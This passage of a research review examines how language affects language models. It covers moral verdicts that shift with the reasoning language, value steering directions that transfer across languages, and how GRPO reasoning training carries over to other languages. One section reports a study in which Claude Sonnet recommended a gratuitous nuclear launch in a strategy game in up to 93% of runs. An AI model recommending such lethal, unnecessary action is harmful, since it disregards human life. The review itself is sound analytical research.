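The averages hide large differences between models. Changing the reasoning language shifted Ernie's blame rate on the Reddit dilemmas by more than 20 points, while changing either the question language or the reasoning language shifted Claude's by less than 3. Ernie, like most of the models, was more lenient in Chinese. Li and colleagues compare this with the leniency that bilingual people show in a foreign language, but the comparison doesn't fit Ernie well, because Chinese is hardly a foreign language for a model built by a Chinese company.

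The exact size of the effects is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The blame rates listed for each model in its appendix give a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an input effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 points on the Chinese ones. At least one entry must be wrong, because Grok's listed blame rates differ by about 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but only 12% of its verdicts flipped, and a rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip. The researchers excluded invalid replies, but that could account for only part of the discrepancy. The reasoning effect is larger in both sets of figures, so that finding is safer than the claim that it is twice as large.

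### Harsher judgments or different priorities?

A model that judges people differently in Chinese may blame them more or less readily overall while weighing the same concerns. Or it may give more weight to some concerns and less to others, for example by excusing people who act out of loyalty to their family but not people who act out of fairness. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly changed in how readily they blamed people.

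To test this, they had five language models score how far the author of each dilemma acted on certain moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ran from −2, for an author who acts against the concern, to +2, for one guided mainly by it. The researchers split authority into authority within the family and authority in institutions, which made seven concerns. They then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

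log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × loyalty + …

P is the probability that the model blames the author. The intercept, b₀, represents severity because it sets the probability of blame when every concern scores 0. The other numbers are weights, and a negative weight means the model is less likely to blame an author who acts on that concern.

Ernie is the clearest case. On the English versions of the Reddit dilemmas, its intercept was 0.218 with English reasoning and −0.729 with Chinese reasoning. Its weight for care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.753. The next table converts these numbers into probabilities of blame, assuming all other concerns score 0.

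| How the author treats care | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against it (−2) | 85% | 69% |
| Neither (0) | 55% | 33% |
| Guided mainly by it (+2) | 21% | 10% |

Ernie blamed every kind of author less when it reasoned in Chinese, but it still judged the careless far more harshly than the caring.

For the models in general, Li and colleagues use a rank correlation to compare the order of a model's seven weights in one language condition with the order in another. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. They report an average of 0.88. The appendix gives a separate result for each model and set of dilemmas, and for the nine models each result appears to be an average over all six pairs of the four conditions. These results imply a mean of about 0.93, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 0.88. The lowest result is 0.83, so the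 order was fairly stable by either average.

However, the order of the weights is a crude measure of priorities, because a weight can change a lot without changing rank. Grok's weight for purity on the Reddit dilemmas went from −0.066 in the all-English condition to −0.321 in the all-Chinese one, nearly five times as large, but Grok's average rank correlation was still 0.98.

The sizes of the changes are more informative. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the intercept by an average of 0.39 and no weight by more than 0.08, which supports the claim about severity. Changing the input language moved the intercept by 0.23 and the weight for loyalty by 0.17. Scores go up to 2, so the change in the loyalty weight can shift a verdict by up to 0.34 on the equation's scale, more than the change in the intercept does. The evidence that models keep their priorities is therefore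 stronger for changes in the reasoning language than for changes in the input language. The loyalty scores are also rough. When two bilingual researchers scored 40 deliberately difficult cases, their agreement with the models on loyalty was only slightly better than chance.

Some of the explanations that models wrote suggest that their priorities change with language, but the equations are better evidence of what usually happens. In one Reddit dilemma, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. In the all-English condition, the model blamed her for violating her brother's privacy. In the all-Chinese condition, it excused her because she acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family. Li and colleagues say that cases like this reveal "genuinely different moral frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that models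 do not adopt a different framework in Chinese. The researchers picked these cases because the verdict flipped and the concerns shifted a lot, whereas the equations cover all the dilemmas. Farid and colleagues' finding that models' verdicts vary more between languages than the moral theories in their explanations do also points towards stable priorities.

### What else the instruction changed

The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model to be a native Chinese speaker, which might lead a model to play a Chinese person or to assume that the people in the dilemma are Chinese. Some explanations suggest that this happened. In another Reddit dilemma, a couple staying with relatives shower together, and the hosts ask them to stop. The model blamed the hosts in the all-English condition but excused them in the all-Chinese condition, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese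 family culture". Nothing in the story indicates that the family is Chinese.

When told to reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas, presented in Chinese, Ernie never complied, so it must have reasoned in Chinese under both instructions. Yet it blamed the author in 43.6% of cases when told to be a native English speaker and in 31.5% when told to be a native Chinese speaker. If those figures are right, the language of its reasoning cannot explain the 12-point gap. The persona could, and so could the language of the final answer, which the instruction also specified.

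Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation on 30 dilemmas and three models. They asked for answers in Chinese but told the models to apply the same ethical principles as in English. If the models had only been adopting a persona, this instruction should have restored the English verdicts.

| Model | Verdicts that differed from English, Chinese persona | Verdicts that differed from English, told to keep English standards |
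|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The explicit instruction reduced the differences from the English verdicts but did not remove them. With so few dilemmas, the percentages for Claude and Qwen each imply a change of just one verdict. Some of the remaining differences may also reflect the ordinary instability of verdicts in close cases. The test is too small to show how much of the effect comes from the persona.

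Poor compliance also affects the comparison between input language and reasoning language. Models nearly always reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some did not reliably reason in English about a Chinese dilemma. Six of the nine complied more than 90% of the time. Among those six, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5. Among the other three (DeepSeek, Grok and Ernie), the reasoning effect was 10.7 points and the input effect 3.1. These three models therefore account for much of the apparent twofold difference.

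The models' Chinese reasoning also had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and Li and colleagues suggest that shorter deliberation might make verdicts more lenient. The amount of reasoning can matter in itself, since *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models express somewhat different values when they reason step by step than when they answer directly. However, English needs several times as many characters as Chinese to express the same content, so the script may account for much of the difference in length. Comparing the number of separate considerations in each piece of reasoning would be fairer.

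Li and colleagues also tried to find out whether the written reasoning affects the verdict, by comparing the same model's replies to the same text in the two reasoning languages. Verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the pairs with the most similar reasoning. The content of the written steps therefore seems to account for only a small part of the differences in verdict, at least by this measure. The rate was only 2.9% where the final explanations were also most alike, but the explanation defends the verdict, so two explanations will naturally resemble each other when the verdicts agree.

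Translation is a less serious problem for the reasoning effect because each comparison uses the same text of the dilemma. When the researchers used Google Translate's translations instead, the reasoning effect was 2.3 times the input effect, much as before.

### Japanese reasoning and a nuclear strike

The study covers only English and Chinese, so it can't show whether other languages would have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used the same crossed design with English and Japanese and gave the model no persona. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory, but the country was already ahead and would win without one. The table shows how often the model recommended a launch, with 30 runs in each condition.

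| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By the formulas above, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points and the input effect is 21.5, so the reasoning language again matters more. The shift is also far larger than in the everyday dilemmas. But this result comes from one model in one scenario, and most of the other models that Touchent tested without the reasoning instruction recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

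The instruction itself had a large effect. With the English prompt, Claude recommended a launch in 40% of runs without the instruction and in 93% when told to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. This 53-point rise is almost as large as the 56-point fall from switching the instruction to Japanese. Li and colleagues specified a reasoning language in all four of their conditions, so their results can't show whether the instruction itself had a similar effect.

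Touchent argues that reasoning in Japanese leads the model to consider morality. When the prompt was in English and gave no reasoning instruction, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. However, the reply format required Claude to state its action before its reasoning, so the moral language may be a justification for a choice it had already made. Any reasoning that influenced the choice must have come earlier, either in a short message to the opponent or in hidden steps whose language Touchent could not observe.

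French prompts also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches in this scenario from 40% to zero, so the effect is not specific to Japanese. Touchent also suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings, but this can explain at most part of the effect.

The direction of the effect depends on the language and the task, so reasoning in a language other than English does not consistently make models more lenient. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made models more forgiving of ordinary people's behaviour, while reasoning in Japanese made Claude less willing to kill. *Language Matters* (2025) found that models produced less toxic text when they reasoned in languages other than the few major ones they tend to favour.

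## Are values represented inside a model in the same way in every language?

When a model's verdict changes with the language, its hidden states may help show whether it is applying a different value or the same value differently. A model that uses the same features across languages for words like "small" may not do so for fairness or patriotism, which are harder to translate exactly.

### Computing a value direction

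Researchers start with pairs of texts in which one expresses a value and the other goes against it. They give each text to the model, record the hidden state, and subtract the state for the opposing text from the state for the other. The value direction is the average of these differences:

v = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] / n

Here n is the number of pairs, a₁ is the state for the text in the first pair that expresses the value, and b₁ is the state for the text that goes against it. The example below uses made-up states with only two numbers each.

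| Pair | Honest text (a) | Dishonest text (b) | Difference (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I admitted the mistake" / "I hid the mistake" | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| "I told her the price" / "I lied about the price" | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The honest text has the higher first number in both pairs, and the differences in the second number cancel out, so the direction is (2, 0).

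Researchers score a new text by multiplying each number in its state by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Suppose an honest French text has the state (−1, 6) and its dishonest counterpart has (−3, 4). With the English direction, (2, 0), they score −2 and −6, so the honest text correctly ranks higher.

These French texts differ by (2, 2). If all French pairs did, the French direction would also be (2, 2). Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is about 0.71, which means the English and French directions are 45 degrees apart, even though the English direction could still rank every French pair correctly.

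Researchers steer a model with a value direction by multiplying the direction by some strength and adding it to the hidden state. For example, adding the honesty direction (2, 0) to the hidden state (1, 2) gives (3, 2), which raises the honesty score from 2 to 6. If the model then chooses honest actions more often, the direction has a causal effect. Any large change to a hidden state can disrupt an answer, so a careful test compares this result with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

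### Does transfer run only one way?

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, looked for a single moral direction in five languages. The models' moral biases differed between languages, but these differences did not necessarily match differences in human opinion.

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of separate values. It covered 16 languages and seven "value concepts": commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. The researchers translated English text pairs into the other languages with Google Translate. They tested three families of models, all since superseded: Meta's LLaMA2-chat, trained overwhelmingly on English; Alibaba's Qwen-chat, trained mainly on English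 and Chinese; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more balanced mix that was 30% English.

For each language, the table shows how often directions computed in that language correctly ranked new pairs in the same language. The model is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat. Guessing would give 50%. Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, was not among the documented languages in the model's training text.

| Concept | English | Chinese | Chichewa |
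|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Deontology | 97.5% | 91.0% | 65.1% |
| Truthfulness | 84.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% |
| Fairness | 78.3% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 77.3% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The model evidently distinguishes these concepts in Chinese as well as in English. The harmfulness figure for Chichewa is suspiciously high, given that the model hardly knew the language. One harmfulness pair contrasts a question about customer groups with a request for hacking code, so a model could tell such texts apart by topic alone. The utilitarianism pairs contrast more and less pleasant situations, such as getting free milkshakes and buying one, so the utilitarianism direction may track pleasantness instead of any moral theory.

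Xu and colleagues then applied directions from one language to pairs in another. They counted a transfer as successful if the transferred direction was at least as accurate as the one computed in the target language. In LLaMA2-chat and Qwen-chat, most successful transfers were from the dominant languages to those with less training text. For example, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat model, none of the directions from the seven other languages matched the English one on English pairs, whereas all seven did in the BLOOMZ model of about the same size. The one-way pattern therefore seems to depend on how unevenly the training text is divided among languages, although the model families also differ in other ways.

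This standard for success exaggerates the asymmetry. A direction taken from another language that ranked 96% of English pairs correctly would still fail, because the English direction ranks 97% correctly. Where a language's own direction performs poorly, one from another language can match it more easily. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat model, 55% of transfers succeeded when the source language had the higher accuracy, compared with 6% when it had the lower. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the question open. Their results show that English directions often work in other languages, but are weaker evidence that other languages' directions fail in English.

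Later experiments confirm that directions computed from English text work in other languages. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed directions for ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition, from a model's replies to real users' questions in English. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered a values questionnaire with a 6-point scale. Steering towards a value raised its score by an average of 1.86 points in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. The experiment didn't test whether directions from other languages work in English. In an experiment cited by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, directions for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way, which is some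 evidence that transfer is asymmetric.

Yoo and colleagues studied a broader disposition in Qwen3-32B, which is whether the model replies as its ordinary assistant self or plays a character, such as an alien or a soldier. They computed the direction that separates these two kinds of reply in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages and 0.577 for low-resource ones.

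Noise explains little of this. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the two English directions had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili directions 0.886. If the English and Swahili directions were actually identical, noise of that size would lower their measured similarity only to about 0.93.

The direction was also shorter in low-resource languages, meaning the model's ordinary and role-playing states were closer together, as the hypothesis of a shared store with uneven access predicts. But the Swahili direction also has a quite different orientation from the English one, so it isn't just a weaker version of it. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the differences either. Chinese is plentiful on the web and had the longest direction of all, yet its similarity to English was only 0.62. In LLaMA2-chat, by contrast, English was the outlier.

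Refusal looks more uniform than this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal depends on nearly parallel directions in the models' activations across 14 languages. However, the models separate harmful from harmless requests less well in some of those languages.

### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

Most of these experiments start from English texts, but *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Chinese ones. Its dataset, C-Voices, covers the twelve "core socialist values" that China's government promotes: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

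The researchers took topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas about them in Chinese. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it for something like nepotism or personal gain. Two reviewers read all 19,200 drafts and kept the 14,400 that both approved. These were then translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and a reviewer checked each language. This gave 86,400 dilemmas across the six languages. The researchers used 12,000 per language to compute directions and 2,400 to test them.

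In the main test, four models rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the value-aligned action resembled their own choice. The table shows the average support for the twelve values, apparently converted to a 100-point scale, with the gain from steering in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |
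| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |

Support varied most in Mistral, by 28 points between Chinese and Russian. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow tourist resorts that would bring growth but could damage wildlife habitats. Approving them counts as upholding freedom, on the grounds that local governments should choose their own path. Mistral rated approval 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Llama's support was notably weaker in Arabic than in other languages.

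If models adopted the values of a language's speakers, support for these values should peak in Chinese. It didn't in any of the four models, and Mistral's support was lowest in Chinese. Mistral was trained mainly on English text, and if it handled the Chinese dilemmas poorly, its ratings would move towards the middle of the scale.

The size of the language effect also depends on the question. When Qwen3-8B saw both actions and had to choose, it favoured the value-aligned one about 62% of the time in all four languages, with a gap of only one point between the highest and lowest. (The paper's table labels these figures as ratings, but they match the choice results in its text.)

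*Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested four models on the same twelve values in Chinese and English. The models supported patriotism more in Chinese than in English, and prosperity and dedication less. The researchers also identified neurons that responded mainly to one value. Switching off the neurons found with Chinese texts reduced support more than switching off those found with English texts, perhaps because Chinese texts about Chinese values give a clearer signal.

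In the C-Voices experiments, the researchers steered the models by adding each direction only in the half of the layers where the two kinds of action differed most. The gains depended more on the model than on the language. The average gain across languages ranged from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 8.8 for Mistral, while the average across models ranged from 3.1 in English to 8.1 in Chinese. But Mistral's gains ranged from 1.8 in Russian to 19.9 in Chinese, and they were larger where its support was lower before steering. A model that already scores 91 can't gain 20 points, so a small gain in Russian doesn't mean the direction is weaker there.

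Directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas raised support in all five other languages tested. Two of these, French and Vietnamese, were tested with translations made for this purpose. The C-Voices researchers conclude that the languages partly share representations of these values.

### What a direction that transfers may contain

If a direction computed in Chinese works in Russian, the model must represent something similarly in both languages, but that something may not be the value itself. In the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, directions for the same value in English and French had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.95. Directions for different values within English averaged about 0.5, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 0. The directions for different values therefore probably share a large component, such as general approval of the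 behaviour described. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar overlap between directions for different moral concerns, and attributes it to a component that marks whether a text is about morality. Either component could transfer perfectly between languages even if the model represented fairness differently in each.

A direction may also make the model more agreeable, which would raise its score because the C-Voices rating question shows only the value-aligned action. Qwen3-8B already rated these actions about 90 when shown them alone, but chose them over an alternative only 62% of the time.

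Han and colleagues found direct evidence of such a component in a second set of directions, which they computed from replies the model gave when told to prioritise a value. These directions shared a component that makes the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation tasks that have nothing to do with values. After the researchers removed whatever each direction had in common with its counterpart from uninstructed replies, the remainder still raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.62 points across the five languages, compared with 2.21 for the full directions.

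Another possibility is that a direction partly encodes the format of the options. The value-aligned action in C-Voices is always option A, so the direction could reflect a preference for that letter, which is the same in the Chinese, English and Japanese versions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, showed how strongly format can affect a direction. They computed directions for the idea of "opposite" from three kinds of prompt and used them to steer Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to the word "salty". The direction from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

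They also built directions from parts of the model that responded to the relation regardless of format. The largest effects of these directions were smaller, but even the direction from multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 35 points. A direction can therefore steer strongly without being the one that best captures the concept.

Translation preserves topic and style along with the value. If the DeepSeek model wrote the value-aligned actions in more formal language, for example, the Russian translations would probably be more formal too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training a simple classifier on the wording alone and checking whether it does as well as the direction. On one test of true and false statements, the wording classifier scored 50%, no better than chance, while directions from two Llama models scored 96% and 99%. Such a classifier would fail to transfer between Chinese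 and Russian simply because the languages have few words in common, so researchers would need to run it on the Chinese originals to find out whether wording alone identifies the value-aligned actions.

Features other than values also transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that directions for features such as metaphor and irony, computed in one language, made models use those features more often in other languages in 23 of 24 comparisons. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), many different directions can change a model's behaviour in the same way, so successful steering can't establish what a direction represents.

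Some results are hard to explain unless the directions represent values. Han and colleagues found that steering towards power made a model seek power more often in a separate test, while steering towards benevolence made it do so less. A general tendency to agree would not produce opposite effects. The parts of their directions shared by instructed and uninstructed replies also roughly formed the circle that psychologists use to describe human values, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. In C-Voices, steering also made models' open-ended replies to a set of Chinese safety questions less harmful, so option labels can't explain all of its results. However, none of these checks compared languages.

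A stronger test would use dilemmas written by native speakers of each language and vary the order of the options. Even then, a direction that transferred between languages would show only that the model can distinguish, for example, loyal from disloyal acts in both. A model could draw that distinction in the same way in Chinese and Russian and still give loyalty more weight in one of them.

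## How far does reasoning trained in one language carry over to others?

Transfer between languages is easier to measure for reasoning than for values such as loyalty or fairness, because researchers can train a model on problems in one language and count how many more it then solves in another. A high score in English doesn't guarantee a high score in other languages. Yang and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems and their translations to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from 2025. It solved 86.2% of them in English, 18.4% in Swahili and 17.6% in Telugu, a language of southern India.

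### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a program rewards each one, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of solutions that score above the group's average more probable, and the tokens of solutions that score below it less probable.

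The usual formula for the comparison is:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

R is the solution's reward, and A, its "advantage", sets how strongly training favours it. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The method also limits how far each update can push a token's probability, which keeps training stable.

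If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So a problem that is useful for training in English may be useless in Swahili if the model never solves it there. The program checks only the answer, but the advantage applies to the whole solution, including the language the model wrote it in.

### One training language at a time

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) applied this method to nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a separate copy on questions in each of 11 languages, and one more copy on all 11. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 solutions per problem, or 256,000 solutions in total.

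A program generated the puzzles from templates, with tasks such as sorting numbers, solving equations or finding a way through a maze. Each type of puzzle started at its easiest level and became harder once the model solved more than 70% of recent attempts at it, so copies that learned from a weaker language still had problems they could sometimes solve.

The table shows part of the results. Each figure is the nine models' average rise in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the same types.

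| Training language | English | Chinese | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 18.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 21.9 | 27.5 | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| Bengali | 21.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 30.7 | 19.9 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 32.2 |
| All 11 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

Training in any of these languages helped in all the others. English training produced about three quarters of the gain that Chinese training did on Chinese puzzles, but only 54% of the gain that Swahili training did on Swahili puzzles. Transfer between closely related languages was almost complete. Spanish training raised French accuracy by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 for French training. Swahili training helped more in English than English training helped in Swahili, so transfer did not run mainly from English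 to other languages.

The hypothesis of a shared store with uneven access predicts a gain that appears everywhere but at a reduced size. However, these copies also received a bonus for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. About 90% of their solutions were in English, even for questions in languages they had not trained on. The table therefore partly measures whether a single English method works on questions in many languages.

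Dobler and colleagues also trained copies with a bonus for reasoning in the language of the question. Training the smallest Qwen base model on Telugu questions raised its average score across 14 languages by 34.6 points with a bonus for English reasoning and by 27.9 points with a bonus for Telugu reasoning. Most of the transfer therefore did not depend on the bonus for English.

The advantage of training in the test language nearly disappeared on puzzle types the models had not practised. On those, Swahili accuracy rose by 7.4 points after Swahili training and 5.9 after English training, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 14.9 on the practised types. Swahili training may therefore have taught the models the wording of particular puzzles in Swahili more than a general ability to reason about Swahili questions.

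Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. On easy mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 17% to 78% in the language of its training. The released Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already post-trained, rose only one point, from 81%. A base model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from 500 steps of training on puzzles. More probably, it learned to apply what it already knew and to present its answer in a form the program could read, and both habits would carry over to any language.

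### Losses that the averages hide

The same training sometimes hurt performance badly. In Dobler and colleagues' tests of harder mathematics in 18 languages, the released Qwen3 models did much worse after this training. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Model | English training | Spanish training | Swahili training | Training on all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.4 | −7.2 | −16.2 | −12.8 |
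| Qwen3-4B | −4.2 | −19.2 | −25.5 | −22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.9 | −8.6 | −25.7 | −8.9 |

Training on English questions mostly prevented the losses, but including English among 11 languages did not reliably do so. The base versions of the same models improved on these problems. On problems in the languages used for training, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 3.4% to 17.5% on average, while the released Qwen3-4B fell from 37.8% to 22.1%. Training on the puzzles may have overwritten some of the skill that the developers' post-training had added. If that post-training was mostly in English, English questions might have helped to preserve the skill, but the experiment did not test this.

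Other losses depended on the language of the question. Some test puzzles had English content, such as words to sort or spell backwards, with instructions in each of the test languages. After Swahili training, Qwen3-4B scored 19.2 points lower on these puzzles when the instructions were in English, but 6.6 points higher when they were in Swahili. If every language used one store equally, the change in score would not depend so much on the language of the instructions.

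Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once, using the same settings for all of them. They also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Better settings might have prevented some of the losses, so the figures show that such losses can happen but not how often they do.

### Copying solutions or finding them

Yang and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how well reasoning carries over to other languages. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,000 English mathematics problems. They used ordinary fine-tuning to teach one copy to reproduce worked solutions, and trained the other with GRPO.

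| Version | English | Average of ten other languages | Average of Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.8% | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 76.8% | 48.2% | 22.1% |
| GRPO | 79.2% | 51.7% | 29.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the English score by 2 points and lowered scores in the three low-resource languages by more than 5 points. GRPO improved all three averages. One possible reason is that GRPO trains a model on its own solutions, which keeps it closer to what it could already do, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate English text it didn't write. The comparison used one model, one set of problems and one test, and the GRPO reward also included a small bonus for answering in the right language.

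*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning generalises across languages better than fine-tuning on examples. It suggests three possible reasons: language mixing during reasoning, the way reinforcement learning samples and selects solutions, and how much semantic shift each kind of training causes. In its experiments, reinforcement learning worked better on non-English data than on English data. Dobler and colleagues' results on puzzles partly support this, since English was often not the best source of transfer, but their results on hard mathematics suggest the opposite.

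Both sets of results strengthen the earlier caution that reasoning might carry over better than values only because developers train the two differently.

### Adding a second language

Yang and colleagues then added Russian translations of the same 1,000 problems to the GRPO training. Average accuracy across 11 languages rose from 54.24% to 57.87%. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which were not in the training data, it rose from 29.5% to 36.3%. Adding six more languages raised the overall average only to 59.5% and lowered English accuracy by about 2 points.

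A copy trained on 2,000 English problems reached 55.82%, so part of the improvement came from having more data. The second language itself accounts for the remaining gain of about 2 points. Translations of the same problems also worked better than a separate set of Russian problems, by about 1 point on average. The choice of language mattered less, since Bengali, German and Chinese helped too.

Training on a second language may have improved how the model writes solutions more than how it finds them. In the main tests, the researchers told the model to answer in the language of the question. When they removed that instruction, the copy trained only on English answered in a different language from the question 76% of the time, presumably English in most cases, and its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.8%. The copy trained on English and Russian kept to the language of the question and scored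 58.4%. Letting the English-only copy change language therefore helped it almost as much as training on Russian problems had helped the other copy.

### A ratio that can mislead

Yang and colleagues measure transfer with the ratio of relative gains introduced earlier, which they call the Multilingual Transferability Index. Suppose English training raises English accuracy from 50% to 60% and Swahili accuracy from 10% to 15%. The relative gains are one fifth in English and one half in Swahili, so the index is 2.5. The gap between the two languages has grown from 40 points to 45, even though an index of 2.5 makes it sound as if Swahili benefited far more than English.

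The index behaves this way because a relative gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the old accuracy, so it tends to be large when the old accuracy is low. When Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model on English problems, its accuracy in Tibetan rose from 0.8% to 15.0%, a relative gain of 1,775%. In Chinese it rose from 28.4% to 33.8%, a relative gain of 19%.

Other ways of comparing the gains can reverse the conclusion. The next table applies three of them to the invented example and to the English-only GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For all three, a value of 1 means the other languages gained as much as English.

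| How the gain is measured | Invented example | English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the old accuracy (the index) | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| In percentage points | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| As a share of the remaining errors | 0.28 | 0.40 |

English training helped the other languages more than it helped English by the measure in the first row, but less than half as much by the measure in the last. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that reasoning transfers "fully" or "weakly" means little unless it specifies the measure.

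The index can also be higher for the weaker model. Averaged over four tests and 11 languages, English training raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 22.45%, with an index of 1.95. The instruction-tuned version started at 22.45%, the same accuracy the base version reached after training, and rose to 23.51%, with an index of 1.23.

### What predicts the remaining gap

Training experiments show how far a gain spreads, but not why a finished model remains worse in some languages. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, looked for the causes by comparing many models on the same problems. They turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Native speakers adapted each template to 15 languages, including the currencies and units. Each template had 20 versions in each language, for a total of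 30,000 questions.

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the model is right. They scaled the effects so that features measured in different units could be compared.

| Feature | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Larger model | +1.77 (the paper also gives 1.88) |
| More web text in the language | +0.77 |
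| Reasoning enabled | +0.67 |
| Grammar further from that of English | −0.25 |

If a model solves half the problems in one language, the effect of 0.77 means it would solve about 68% in an otherwise similar language with one standard deviation more text on the web. By the same equation, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi, a language of western India, as one with 10 billion does in English.

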